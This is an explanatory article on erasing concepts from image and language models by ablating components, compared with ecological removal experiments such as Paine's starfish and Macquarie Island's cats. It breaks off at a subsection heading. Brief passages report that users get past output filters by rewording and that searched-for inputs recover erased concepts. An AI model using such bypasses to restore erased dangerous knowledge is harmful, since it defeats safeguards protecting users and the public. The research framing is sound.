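# Predicting off-target damage when components are removed from a generative model to erase a concept

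## Concept erasure by removal, and why ecology offers a comparison

Concept erasure means changing a trained generative model so that it no longer produces or uses one chosen concept, the target. The target may be a painter's style, a celebrity's face, nudity or, in a language model, instructions for making a weapon. Some developers do this by finding and switching off the components that carry the target. A component is any part of a network that a developer can remove on its own, such as a neuron, an attention head, a connection, a block of weights or a direction in activation space (a pattern of activity spread over many neurons). A component that carries the target often serves other concepts too, so removing it can unintentionally harm other abilities. Other components can also take over the lost function, and later training can bring the concept back. Ecologists have spent decades measuring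 close counterparts of all three outcomes after removing a species from a community.

### Why developers erase concepts

Image models learn from more web pictures and captions than anyone can screen completely. According to *VisualErase* (2026), the resulting models can reproduce copyrighted artistic styles, recognisable people and explicit content. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer list of reasons for removing material from language models, including the "right to be forgotten" in European privacy law, copyrighted books, and knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons.

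Developers have alternatives to removing components. The most direct is to clean the training data and retrain from scratch, but *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) points out how much computing this takes, which rules it out for most purposes. Filters on prompts or finished pictures need little computing and leave the model unchanged. Users get past them by rewording the request, which *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) gives as a reason for intervening inside the model. A developer can also fine-tune the finished model, training it a little further with an objective that steers it away from the target concept. Fine-tuning may change any of the weights, whereas removal switches off selected parts and leaves all other weights unchanged.

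Erasing a concept also differs from forgetting particular data. Suppose a photographer withdraws fifty pictures of horses. The developer must then produce a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on those fifty. Such a model still draws horses, because it was trained on thousands of others. Triantafillou and colleagues call this kind of forgetting untraining. Erasing "horse" has a stricter standard, because the reference is a model that was never trained on any picture of a horse.

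### How a text-to-image model draws a horse

From here on, the target concept is "horse". As we erase it, we will also watch "donkey", a neighbour concept close to the target in meaning, and "castle", which has little to do with it.

*Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) notes that researchers designed and tested most erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.x, an openly available image model. Its design, latent diffusion, comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* by Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021). Newer image models work somewhat differently, and erasure methods need to be adapted to run on them, so results from Stable Diffusion 1.x may not carry over.

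Given the prompt "a horse in front of a castle", the model passes the words through a text encoder, a language network that turns each word or word-piece into a vector. It then fills the latent, a small grid of numbers that represents the picture in compressed form, with random noise. Working on the latent takes much less computation than working on the pixels. A second network, the U-Net, estimates how much of the latent is noise, and the program subtracts some of that noise. This cycle usually repeats about fifty times, and then a decoder expands the cleaned latent into a picture. Most of the model's parameters are in the U-Net, which has about 860 million, compared with 123 million in the text encoder, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

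The U-Net acquires this ability from real pictures to which the developers have added a known amount of noise. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y))\rVert^2\,\right],$$

where $\epsilon$ is the true noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's estimate of it, $z_t$ the noisy latent at step $t$, and $\tau(y)$ the encoded caption.

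The prompt steers the U-Net through a mechanism called cross-attention. At each location in the latent the U-Net computes a query vector $Q$ from the picture so far, and from each word vector it computes a key $K$ and a value $V$. The match between query and key sets how much of that word's value flows to that location:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

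with $d$ the length of the vectors. A patch that is turning into a muzzle would draw mostly on "horse", and the patch behind it on "castle". The same weights run at every denoising step. A neuron missing from the U-Net is therefore missing some fifty times in the making of one picture, and whatever goes wrong at an early step becomes part of the input to the next.

### How a language model passes information along

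A transformer language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe its workings as a series of additions to a shared vector. Each token starts as a vector, which travels up through the layers while every component adds something to it; researchers call this running total the residual stream. An attention head gathers information from the current and earlier tokens and adds it to the current one. A neuron in a feed-forward block computes a single number from the stream, its activation, and adds a fixed vector in proportion to that number. At the top, a matrix $W_U$ converts the total into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next:

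$$\text{logits}=\Big(x+\sum_{\text{heads}}\text{output}+\sum_{\text{feed-forward blocks}}\text{output}\Big)W_U .$$

Here $x$ is the starting vector. Because this is a sum, one can calculate a component's direct effect, which is how much it adds to the score of, say, "horse" as the next word. The component also has an indirect effect, because later components take the altered stream as their input. Zeroing a head in layer 5 removes one term from the sum and also changes the terms for layers 6 and above. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states formally that the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions.

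### Switching parts off, and other ways to erase

To ablate a component is to switch it off by setting its output to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to the value it takes on some other input. The choice can matter because the rest of the network may never have received a zero from that component in training, and then part of the measured damage comes from the unfamiliar value. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. They had found that setting 90 neurons to zero reduced the model's scores on four benchmarks to zero. Holding the same neurons at their average value had the same result, so the damage in that case did not come from the choice of zero.

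Unlike ablation, some erasure methods leave every component in place. *ActErase* (2026) replaces activations while the image model runs and needs no training. Unified Concept Editing uses a formula to recalculate the matrices that turn words into keys and values, so that "horse" sends the U-Net the signal for something else. Erased Stable Diffusion fine-tunes the model away from the target. Gradient ascent, the bluntest of these methods, trains the model so that pictures of the target become less likely.

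These methods can give the same picture for the prompt "horse" but differ in how easily the erased concept can be recovered. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) tested seven of them on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten objects and three art styles as targets. An automatic classifier still found the target in 4.4% of pictures after Unified Concept Editing and in 0.6% after gradient ascent. When the researchers searched for an artificial text input that would bring the target back, the rates were 71.2% and 0.6%. The paper calls the first pattern avoidance, because the model can still draw the concept but is guided away from it, and the second destruction. Gradient ascent also did more damage to unrelated concepts, which the classifier recognised in 52.2% of pictures, compared with 75.0% after Unified Concept Editing.

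### What to measure after an erasure

Loss of the target is the drop in performance on the concept the developer meant to erase. If a classifier finds a horse in 95 of 100 pictures before an erasure and in 5 of 100 afterwards, the loss is 90 percentage points.

Off-target damage is the loss of performance on anything other than the erased concept. If the score for donkeys falls from 90 to 60 and the score for castles falls from 90 to 88, the damage is 30 points for donkeys and 2 for castles. *I-CARE* (2026) uses the word "interference" for harm to related concepts that the model should have kept. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warns that removing a set of facts from the training data might also change a model's answers about seemingly unrelated facts, and that such effects are not necessarily predictable. Tests limited to related concepts, such as donkeys, would miss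 these effects.

The 30-point drop on "donkey" is measured against the original model, but the ideal reference is a model that never saw a horse. That model might also draw donkeys less well, if pictures of horses had helped the original learn about hooves and manes. Some of the drop may therefore be a proper result of erasing "horse" rather than a fault of the method. Triantafillou and colleagues discuss a measure of this kind of dependence called cross-influence, which is the change in a model's success on one example when another example is absent from training. Estimating it requires retraining models without the examples in question, so the original model remains the practical reference.

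Compensation is the share of a removed part's function that other parts take over. If a head directly adds 10 points to the logit for "horse", and ablating it lowers that logit by only 6, the rest of the network has compensated for 4 points, or 40%. Compensation that happens as the network runs, without further training, is called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports it in language models.

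Regrowth is the return of an erased concept through further training. For example, horses might appear in 5 of 100 pictures after erasure, then in 70 after someone fine-tunes the model on new material. The artificial inputs in the experiment by Lu and colleagues did not cause regrowth, because the weights stayed the same. Those inputs revealed that the erasure had been incomplete from the start.

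### The comparison with ecology

Ecologists also measure the importance of a part by taking it away. Power, Tilman and colleagues (1996), in *Challenges in the Quest for Keystones*, define the community importance of species $i$ as

$$CI_i=\frac{t_N-t_D}{t_N}\cdot\frac{1}{p_i},$$

where $t_N$ is some trait of the intact community, such as the number of species in it, $t_D$ is the same trait after the deletion of species $i$, and $p_i$ is that species' share of the community before the deletion, usually by biomass. A species whose effect matches its abundance scores 1 or −1. A keystone species scores far beyond that in either direction. The measure covers direct and indirect effects together, so the experiment has to last long enough for the indirect ones to show. A removal that the experimenter keeps up until the rest of the system has settled is a press removal.

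The correspondences with a trained network are these:

| Ecological community | Trained network |
|---|---|
| Species | Component |
| Interaction strength: how far one species changes the numbers of another | Coupling: how far switching off one component changes the output of another |
| Abundance of a species | Performance on a behaviour, such as drawing a donkey |
| New arrivals from outside | Further training |

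The analogy is loosest where it matches species abundance to model performance. An ecologist removes one species and counts others, whereas a developer removes components and scores the model's behaviours. No single component represents a concept such as "donkey".

The formula does not transfer cleanly to models either. Ji and colleagues call the 90 neurons in Llama keystone neurons, though the main text of their paper borrows the word without discussing ecology. These neurons make up 0.0072% of the model's total, and removing them lowers its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 0.713 to zero. That gives a community importance of nearly 14,000. Removing 90 neurons picked at random lowers the score only to 0.706, yet their community importance would still be about 136. On a coding benchmark, where the random removal happened to raise the score slightly, it would be about −340.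 Dividing by such a small share turns noise into large numbers. Power and colleagues guard against this by also requiring that the total effect be large enough to detect and to alter the system profoundly, which rules out the random neurons.

Several published works compare ecosystems with neural networks, mostly in relation to learning. Power, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *What can ecosystems learn?*, match species density with neural activation, and species' effects on each other with connection strengths. They show that natural selection on those effects can, under certain conditions, act like a simple learning rule. *Generic Criticality in Ecological and Neuronal Networks* (2015) applies similar models of competition to species and neurons. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, trained small networks on clock arithmetic and treated the rival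 internal representations as species. Linear equations inspired by predator-prey equations fitted the representations' rise and decline well. Shah and Khan (2026), in *Pruning as Evolution*, describe pruning during training as "population extinction". The more familiar parallel for ablation is the lesion study in neuroscience, on which *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) bases its approach. None of these works uses the record of species removals to forecast the side effects of an erasure. The comparison is therefore an analogy that can supply hypotheses and study designs, but evidence about models has to come from experiments on models.

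The comparison also fails in some respects. In a desert plot without its kangaroo rats, other seed-eaters can breed and spread over the years. A trained network's parts do not reproduce, and its weights are fixed while it runs, so any compensation without further training must happen within a single run. Anything like regrowth requires training the model again. The two systems also get their structure differently. Power, Watson and colleagues concede that learning procedures designed for the purpose organise a neural network, while selection on individuals shapes the links between species.

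A network also divides into parts less neatly than an ecological community divides into species. Nordfors (2026), in *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, silenced the neurons that carry the idea of a tipping point in Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model. The model could no longer name that pattern in a text about a collapsing ecosystem, but it still recognised that the text was about ecology. Each silenced set held between 40,000 and 53,000 neurons, about 4% of the total. Very few of these neurons served only one pattern or topic, and the selective effect came from the set as a whole. A list of neurons to remove is therefore partly the researcher's own construction, unlike a list of species.

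Researchers can copy a network exactly, remove a different part from each copy, and test every copy on the same prompts. An ecologist has only a handful of plots, no two alike, and one chance with each. DeepMind (2018) noted that neuroscientists cannot match the precision with which researchers delete single artificial neurons, and *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* adds that recordings from a network are free of noise and fatigue. Even with copies, though, researchers cannot test every combination of removals. Ji and colleagues count 1,245,184 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, which makes about 775 billion pairs alone. Ecologists cannot test every combination either, even with far fewer species. Power, Tilman and colleagues suggest removing one or two strongly interacting species, monitoring many of the others, and estimating the direct and indirect effects from a statistical model of which species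 affects which.

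## Field experiments and eradications that removed a species

### Paine's starfish

The best-known removal in ecology began in June 1963 at Mukkaw Bay, Washington State, when Robert Paine cleared a stretch of rocky shore of the predatory starfish *Pisaster ochraceus* and kept it clear. He left the starfish on the adjacent stretch as a control. *Food Web Complexity and Species Diversity* (Paine, 1966) reported that barnacles and mussels came to dominate the cleared rock, while the control hardly changed. According to *Purple Sea Star*, a teaching resource from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, the cleared stretch went from 16 species to 8 after a year and to one after five years, a mussel that the starfish normally ate. Other accounts start from 15 species.

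Much of this loss was indirect. Algae disappeared because mussels, no longer eaten by starfish, took their place on the rock. Paine later moved to Tatoosh Island, off the same coast, because beachcombers kept tampering with his plots at Mukkaw Bay. He cleared the starfish there too and saw the same thing happen, as Scientific American's *The Man Whose Dynasty Changed Ecology* recounts.

The community importance index puts a number on an effect like this. Take the number of species as the trait. The shore went from 16 species to 8, and if the starfish made up 2% of the biomass (an invented figure), its community importance would be

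$$CI=\frac{16-8}{16}\cdot\frac{1}{0.02}=25 .$$

The effect would be 25 times what one would expect from the starfish's abundance alone. A species that had the same effect but made up half of the biomass would score 1. Paine originally used the term "keystone species" for a predator that keeps a competing species from taking over. Power and colleagues widened it to cover species that act in other ways, such as burrowing gophers and seed-carrying ants.

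However, the result depends heavily on the trait. Lafferty and Suchanek (2016), in *Revisiting Paine's 1966 sea star removal experiment*, point out that the mussels crowded out seven species that live attached to the rock, but a mussel bed shelters more than 300 others. Removing the starfish therefore increased diversity across the whole community. If the full count had risen from 200 species to 300 (again invented figures), the index would be −25 instead of 25. The overall effect of erasing a concept may likewise depend on which other concepts a test includes.

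The starfish's effect also depended on location. On wave-beaten headlands in Oregon it has the keystone effect that Paine found, but in sheltered spots, sometimes only tens of metres away, other researchers found its effect weak or absent. Fewer young mussels arrived there, and at one site shifting sand buried the mussels before predators could have much effect. Power and colleagues cite a survey of well-studied marine and freshwater cases that looked for traits that could identify a keystone species in advance. Systems with and without keystone predation both had predators that preferred to eat the dominant competitor, so this seemingly obvious trait did not distinguish them. Eleven other traits of predators, prey and habitats did no better. Power and colleagues were pessimistic about ever compiling a field guide to strong interactors from species traits alone.

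Observing the intact community can also mislead. A prey species may be rare in a predator's diet because the predator has already eaten most of it. The link between the two then looks trivial, yet the prey may multiply dramatically once the predator is gone. This is a large part of the case for removal experiments, and also a reason for caution when predicting the effects of a removal from how active each part looks beforehand.

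### Kangaroo rats at Portal

A desert experiment near Portal, Arizona, has run long enough to show that removing the same animals had different effects in different decades. Since 1977, researchers have kept kangaroo rats, the largest and dominant seed-eating rodents there, out of some of the site's 24 fenced plots, each 50 metres square. Small holes in these plots' fences let the smaller rodents through, and the control plots have larger holes that let all the rodents in. Every month researchers trap the rodents alive, identify them and weigh them.

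Diaz and Ernest (2022), in *Maintenance of community function through compensation breaks down over time*, used the records from February 1988 to January 2020 for four control plots and four exclosures, the plots without kangaroo rats. They estimated each animal's energy use from its body mass $m$ in grams as $5.69\,m^{0.75}$, so that an animal twice as heavy uses about 1.7 times as much energy. Adding up the animals gives the energy use of a whole community, which roughly tracks how much seed it consumes. Their measure of compensation is

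$$C=\frac{SG_E-SG_C}{KR_C},$$

where $SG_E$ and $SG_C$ are the energy use of the small seed-eaters on exclosures and on controls, and $KR_C$ is the energy use of kangaroo rats on controls. If the small rodents use no more energy on the exclosures than on the controls, compensation is zero. If their extra use equals everything the kangaroo rats would have used, compensation is 100%.

Diaz and Ernest also calculated total energy use on the exclosures as a percentage of the total on the controls. They divided the record into three periods, with these averages and 95% intervals:

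| Period | Kangaroo rats' share of energy use on controls | Compensation | Total energy use on exclosures, relative to controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–1997 | 92% | 18% (8–29%) | 30% (20–40%) |
| 1997–2010 | about 70% | 58% (48–67%) | 71% (62–79%) |
| 2010–2020 | about 70% | 28% (17–38%) | 50% (40–60%) |

For the first twenty years, the small rodents had little competition for seeds but made up little of the loss. Then Bailey's pocket mouse (*Chaetodipus baileyi*), which is close to kangaroo rats in size, arrived from the surrounding region. It soon accounted for 72% of energy use on the exclosures, compared with 11% on the controls. Around 2010 its numbers collapsed across the site, and its share on the exclosures fell to 26%. No other species filled the gap. The mouse was still present, so compensation fell because one species had become less able to replace another. Diaz and Ernest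 suspect that the site was always marginal for the mouse, which prefers shrubbier ground, and that a period of poor plant growth followed by two severe droughts led to the collapse, but their data do not establish the cause.

The last two columns of the table do not move together. Compensation in the final decade was statistically indistinguishable from its level in the first period, yet total energy use on the exclosures was clearly higher, at 50% of the control level instead of 30%. The definitions explain this. Let $k$ be the kangaroo rats' share of energy use on the controls. If one ignores the occasional intruder, all the energy use on an exclosure belongs to small rodents, and the ratio of the two totals works out as

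$$R=1-k\,(1-C).$$

The term $k$ is the share that the removal takes away directly, and $1-C$ is the fraction of that loss that the remaining species don't replace. With $k=0.70$ and $C=0.28$, the formula gives 50%, which matches the observed figure. If kangaroo rats had still accounted for 92% of energy use, the same compensation would have left the exclosures at 34%. Over the decades the grassland at Portal turned to shrubs, which give small rodents shelter from predators, and the kangaroo rats' share of the total shrank on the controls as well. The removal came to reduce the community's energy use by less mainly because kangaroo rats accounted for less of it.

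The same arithmetic applies to ablation. A model that keeps half its score after losing a component may have compensated for much of the loss, or it may never have relied much on that component. To tell which, researchers need to measure separately how much the component contributed before the removal.

The comparison between exclosures and controls in any one month is a proper experiment. The comparison between decades is weaker, because the weather, the vegetation and the pool of species all changed together, and Diaz and Ernest defined the periods by the pocket mouse's rise and fall. The researchers also removed three species of kangaroo rat at once, so the results cannot show whether one mattered more than the others. Power and colleagues call such a set of species a keystone guild, and consider identifying one a useful provisional finding.

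At Portal, the removal's strong effects on the desert community took more than ten years to appear. The funding had ended by then, and the finding owes much to the two ecologists who kept the plots going. A twenty-year study would have recorded little compensation, while a thirty-year study would have recorded a great deal. Effects tend to appear sooner in water, partly because algae are short-lived. In tropical forests, the full effects of losing the top predators take decades to centuries to appear.

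The 58% compensation at Portal depended on the arrival of a new species, so it is a poor guide to how much a network can compensate without further training. The 18% compensation by resident species alone is a closer comparison, though even that includes the effects of years of breeding.

### Reopening the plots

In March 2015 the researchers at Portal changed the treatment on half of the plots and let kangaroo rats back into some of them. In *Established rodent community delays recovery of dominant competitor following experimental disturbance*, Christensen, Simpson and Ernest (2019) compared three plots that had lacked only kangaroo rats with three from which the researchers had removed all rodents, using four plots that had always been open as controls. Kangaroo rats reached control numbers within three months on the plots that had been nearly empty, but took another 21 months on the plots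 where smaller rodents already lived.

The timing does not support the obvious explanation, that the residents fought the newcomers off, because the smaller rodents fell back to control numbers within a few months, long before the kangaroo rats had recovered. Christensen and colleagues then looked at the plants, since decades without kangaroo rats might have left less suitable vegetation. The plant communities did differ between treatments, but treatment explained less than 5% of the variation in their composition. Fewer new kangaroo rats arrived on the occupied plots, but animals of the most common species survived better there than elsewhere once they had settled. Something discouraged entry without harming the animals that got in, but Christensen and colleagues did not establish what it was.

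Each treatment had only three plots, but the difference between three months and two years is large. It suggests that how quickly a species returns depends on what happened in the gap it left, as well as on how thoroughly it was removed. For an erased concept, the comparable variable would be what the model has learned to produce in its place.

### Dingoes, foxes and mesopredator release

Large predators kill smaller ones and compete with them for food. Ecologists therefore expect the smaller ones, or mesopredators, to multiply when a large predator disappears, and they call this mesopredator release. For example, killing dingoes, Australia's largest land predators, could harm native mammals if it increases the numbers of foxes and feral cats that eat them.

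Castle, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Terrestrial mesopredators did not increase after top-predator removal*, tested whether smaller predators increase when dingoes are removed from two livestock areas in semi-arid Australia, Morven and Tambo. Earlier removal experiments had found no such increase, but critics objected that new dingoes kept moving in, so the smaller predators were never really free of them. At Morven and Tambo, landholders built dingo-proof fences and then trapped, shot and poisoned the dingoes inside. The researchers counted tracks on sand plots inside and outside the fences over four to five years. The numbers of foxes, cats and goannas (large predatory lizards) changed in essentially the same way on both sides of the fences. Foxes and cats also did not tend to be scarcer where dingoes were common.

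This is the most direct field evidence against an expected cascade, but it is narrower than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, dingoes were suppressed to undetectable levels at two sites. In the results, this happened only at Morven, where trappers took 354 dingoes in the first year after the fence closed. At Tambo, dingoes declined more slowly inside the fence than outside it, so that site hardly tests the theory. Even at Morven, dingoes disappeared from the tracks only around 2016 and monitoring stopped in 2018, so the smaller predators had only two or three years to respond. Foxes and cats were scarce throughout, and each seasonal trend rests on four or five surveys, so a doubling in their numbers would be easy to miss.

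Landholders at Morven also laid poisoned bait at least twice a year, and Castle and colleagues note that predator control in Australia often targets dingoes, foxes and cats at once. The trappers reported catching no foxes or cats, but there is no such record of what the bait killed, and it may have kept fox numbers low. The experiment therefore shows that removing dingoes this way did not produce a boom in smaller predators, but it does not quite show that dingoes had not been suppressing them.

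*Mesopredator Management* (Molsher, Newsome and colleagues, 2017) reports an earlier experiment at four sites around Lake Burrendong in New South Wales, where dingoes had long been absent and the remaining predators were foxes and cats, the smaller of the two. After 16 months of observation, the researchers began shooting and poisoning foxes at two of the sites. Over the following seasons, foxes were on average about 4 to 11 times scarcer there than at the untreated sites. The number of cats did not change, but cats at the sites with fewer foxes ate more invertebrates and carrion and hunted more in the open. Small animals in open country could therefore face more danger from cats, which a count of cats would miss. Unlike most fox control, the experiment had a before-and-after comparison and untreated sites, but with two sites of each kind it could have detected only a large change in cat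 numbers.

Routine control programmes provide much less evidence. In Booderee National Park, on Australia's south-eastern coast, managers have poisoned foxes since 1999 and stepped up the baiting in 2003. Brushtail possums have since increased and native bush rats have declined. One possible explanation is that having fewer foxes allowed possums to increase, and the possums displaced the rats. *Environmental variables influence patterns of mammal co-occurrence following introduced predator control* (Kanishka, Blanchard and colleagues, 2023) examined 14 years of trapping at up to 129 sites in the park. Bush rats were somewhat scarcer where possums were common, but their numbers were more closely linked to wildfires, falling after a fire and recovering in the years that followed. The study had no comparable area without fox control, so it could not establish what the baiting had caused.

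### Cats and rabbits on Macquarie Island

Macquarie Island is 34 kilometres long and lies about halfway between Australia and Antarctica. Sealers brought cats there in the early nineteenth century and rabbits in the 1870s, and rats and mice came ashore by accident. By the middle of the twentieth century, rabbits were stripping the vegetation. From 1978 managers released the Myxoma virus, which kills rabbits, and the rabbit population fell by around nine-tenths. *While the cat's away*, a press summary from Innovations Report, gives a fall from 130,000 to under 20,000, whereas *Introduced species and extreme weather as key drivers of reproductive output* (Cleeland, Pardo and colleagues, 2020) gives one from about 300,000 to 30,000 or fewer.

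Cats were also killing an estimated 60,000 seabirds a year, so managers eradicated them, killing the last one in 2000. The rabbits then surged. By 2007 the vegetation had changed on nearly 40% of the island, and the change was moderate to severe on almost 20%. Tall tussock and large-leaved herbs gave way to grazed lawn or bare ground. Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues (2009), in *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island*, blamed the removal of the cats. The case became a standard warning about removing one species from a system of many interacting species.

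Dowding, Murphy and three colleagues disputed this the same year in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island*. One of the five was from the Tasmanian parks service, which had run the eradication. They argued that the virus had failed at almost the same time as the cats disappeared. Supplies became irregular in 1999. The manufacturer made a last batch in October 2000 with an expiry date of April 2002, and staff used it ever more sparingly until it ran out in 2006. Two decades of low rabbit numbers had also let the vegetation grow back, so the rabbits had plenty to eat, and several warm autumns may have helped their young survive.

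Dowding and colleagues doubted that cats had ever controlled the rabbits. Rabbits had become established on an island that already had cats, and had reached very high numbers in the 1970s with cats still present. Bergstrom's group had calculated that the cats could eat 4,000 to 13,700 rabbits, possibly the whole population. Dowding and colleagues replied that 2,000 surviving females would produce almost 40,000 young in a year. They also noted that the original statistical models treated the virus as either present or absent, so they could not account for its declining supply. When those models covered the whole record from 1974, the virus and rainfall best predicted rabbit numbers. Cats were a significant predictor only when the virus was left out.

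Bergstrom's group answered some of this well. Seabirds had been far more plentiful when the rabbits first arrived, so the cats had other things to eat; by 1997 rabbits were their main food. The group also obtained the parks service's figures on how many rabbits staff had shot each year with pellets soaked in the virus. In *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*, Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues put these figures into new models for 1991 to 2006. They attributed an increase of about 20,000 rabbits to removing the cats using one set of population estimates, and about 40,000 using another. The virus had a significant effect only with the first set of estimates, and they described that effect as small.

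That description may understate the virus's effect. The models predict the base-10 logarithm of rabbit numbers. In the first set of estimates, the absence of cats adds 0.165, which means about 46% more rabbits. Each rabbit hit with the virus subtracts only 0.00034, but the scale on the group's chart of annual hits runs to 1,600. A year with 500 hits would subtract 0.17, slightly more than the absence of cats adds. On the group's own coefficients, losing the virus could have mattered about as much as losing the cats.

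The models also cover only 16 years on Macquarie Island, and both changes came close together in that period. Dowding and colleagues suggest that the two may have reinforced each other, since rabbits blinded by the disease are easier for cats to catch. Bergstrom and colleagues acknowledge that they could not estimate such an interaction. Separating the effects would take four islands: one with both controls, one with neither, and one with each alone. Researchers can routinely make the same four-way comparison with copies of a trained network.

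Later accounts mostly list several causes. Cleeland and colleagues name the loss of the cats, the weakening virus, a warmer climate and the regrown vegetation, without ranking them. Keith Springer, a co-author of the critique, still gave more weight to the virus and the food supply than to the loss of the cats in *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic* (2016). The removal of the cats very probably contributed to the surge, but the island's history is not enough to determine how much of the damage it explains.

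The damage extended beyond the plants to albatrosses. Cleeland and colleagues followed three species from 1995 to 2014. Cats seldom if ever attacked nesting albatrosses, so a list of the cats' prey would not have shown that these birds were at risk. Yet at the rabbits' peak the modelled chance that an adult would breed in a given year had dropped by 26% to 50%, depending on the species, probably because grazing and landslips had ruined the nesting slopes. For two of the species the drop came four and a half years after the island-wide peak in rabbits. Part of that delay may be because those two nest in the south, where rabbit numbers peaked about four and a half years later than in the north. Either way, a survey of albatrosses in the first years after the eradication would have found little wrong.

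By 2008 and 2009 the rabbits had begun to decline without cats or fresh virus to control them, perhaps because they had eaten so much of the vegetation. Managers then set out to remove the remaining rabbits, rats and mice together. A second virus killed an estimated 80–90% of the rabbits, helicopters spread poisoned bait in 2011, and hunters with dogs found only 13 more rabbits. In 2014, after more than two years of searching without finding another rabbit, the managers declared all three species gone. Vegetation has since recovered substantially, and the albatrosses' breeding rates rose again as the rabbits disappeared. However, gentoo penguins are declining for unknown reasons, and the Australian Antarctic Division acknowledges gaps in the monitoring.

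### Working out how much damage is tolerable

On Christmas Island, an Australian territory in the Indian Ocean, managers faced a similar choice with very little data. Feral cats there eat the adults and chicks of the red-tailed tropicbird, a ground-nesting seabird, and black rats eat the eggs and chicks. The cats also eat the rats, so removing the cats might let the rats multiply and leave the birds no better off.

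Plein, O'Brien and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling total predation to avoid perverse outcomes from cat control*, did not try to forecast what the rats would do. They asked how many rats the birds could withstand. From the energy that each predator needs and the share of its diet made up of birds or eggs, they estimated how many tropicbirds one cat or one rat would take in a breeding season. They then found the combinations at which the young birds surviving to breed would just replace the adults lost. The result is a straight line:

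$$N_{\text{rats}} = 1607 - 77\,N_{\text{cats}} .$$

The tropicbirds decline above this line. About 1,600 rats alone would be enough to cause a decline, as would 21 cats alone. Removing a cat helps the birds unless it leads to more than 77 additional rats.

The uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for the number of rats equivalent to one cat runs from 30 to 174, and the interval for the number of rats the birds could withstand runs from 103 to 5,910. The data on the cats' diet come from the Galápagos and those on the rats' diet from New Zealand, while the figure for eggs is an assumption. The calculation also doesn't show that the rats would increase at all. It does give managers a rat count to watch for, and rats are easier to count on a forested island than seabirds that spend most of their lives at sea. A developer who cannot forecast the damage from an erasure could likewise decide in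 advance how large a loss on each neighbour concept would make the erasure not worthwhile.

### How common such surprises are

Reviewers disagree on how often removing a species backfires. Plein and colleagues, summarising earlier reviews, describe mesopredator release as pervasive but not ubiquitous, and as notoriously difficult to predict. Castle and colleagues argue that in dingo research, nearly all the evidence for it comes from single surveys and correlations, and nearly all the evidence against it from large experiments. They say the same of studies from North America, Asia, Europe and southern Africa. Other ecologists dispute this reading, and Castle and colleagues are hardly neutral, since members of their team ran several of the experiments they rely on. Their point about study design still matters, because single surveys and correlations cannot distinguish a cascade from the effects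 of drought.

The evidence on eradications is thinner. Managers commonly remove one invasive species from a place that has several, yet Ballari, Kuebbing and Nuñez (2016), in *Potential problems of removing one invasive species at a time*, found that few studies look at how invasive vertebrates interact. After managers eradicated rats from Palmyra Atoll in the Pacific, native trees recovered, but so did introduced coconut palms, whose seeds the rats had been eating. *An invasive appetite*, a study of the diet of island mice, puts the cost of controlling the palms at more than $2.2 million and notes that few researchers have examined this kind of side effect. Nobody can tell from a collection of striking cases how often eradications have side effects, because ecologists have little reason to write about eradications that had none.

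The nearest thing to a base rate comes from studies that measured many effects in one community, whether or not any of them looked interesting. Power and colleagues describe three such studies. Paine measured the effects of seven grazing invertebrates on young kelp, a second team measured those of praying mantises on more than a dozen groups of insects and other arthropods, and a third measured those of birds, fish and invertebrates on the animals of mudflats and mussel beds. In all three, most effects were close to zero and a few were strong. These results suggest that removing a species picked at random would usually have little effect, and that the famous cases come from the small group of species with strong effects.

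However, Paine took his measurements after only eight months and the mantis team after only 21 days. That is long enough to detect a predator's direct effect on its prey, but not a chain of effects like the one from cats to albatrosses. Paine's kelp plots were also a deliberately simplified community. Power and colleagues therefore treat it as unknown how community importance is distributed among the species in a natural community.

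## Calculating how a removal spreads through a network of interactions

Ecologists cannot test every removal, so they also try to calculate the outcome from measurements of how strongly each species directly affects the others. The calculation is simple algebra, but small measurement errors can reverse the result.

### From direct effects to net effects

*Perturbation experiments in community ecology* (Bender, Case and Gilpin, 1984) distinguished pulse experiments from press experiments. In a pulse experiment, an ecologist changes a species' numbers once, for example by trapping half the voles in a field, and then leaves the community alone. The earliest reactions show which species the voles affect directly. In a press experiment, the ecologist keeps trapping (a press removal), and the levels at which the species settle reflect both direct and indirect effects.

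The community matrix connects the two. Take a community at a stable steady state, where every population's growth rate per head is zero. The entry $J_{ij}$ of the matrix is the change in the growth rate of species $i$ when species $j$ becomes slightly more common. The diagonal entries are usually negative, because most species limit their own growth. (Ecologists have given the name "community matrix" to several related matrices, a confusion that Novak, Yeakel and colleagues (2016), in *Characterizing species interactions to understand press perturbations*, set out to clear up.)

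Now apply a small, constant press $p$ to the growth rates. The populations shift by amounts $\delta$ until the growth rates return to zero, which means that the shift must exactly cancel the press:

$$J\delta+p=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta=-J^{-1}p .$$

The negative inverse of the matrix of direct effects is therefore the matrix of net effects. Each column gives the response of every species to a press on one species, summed over all routes.

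### An owl, voles and mice

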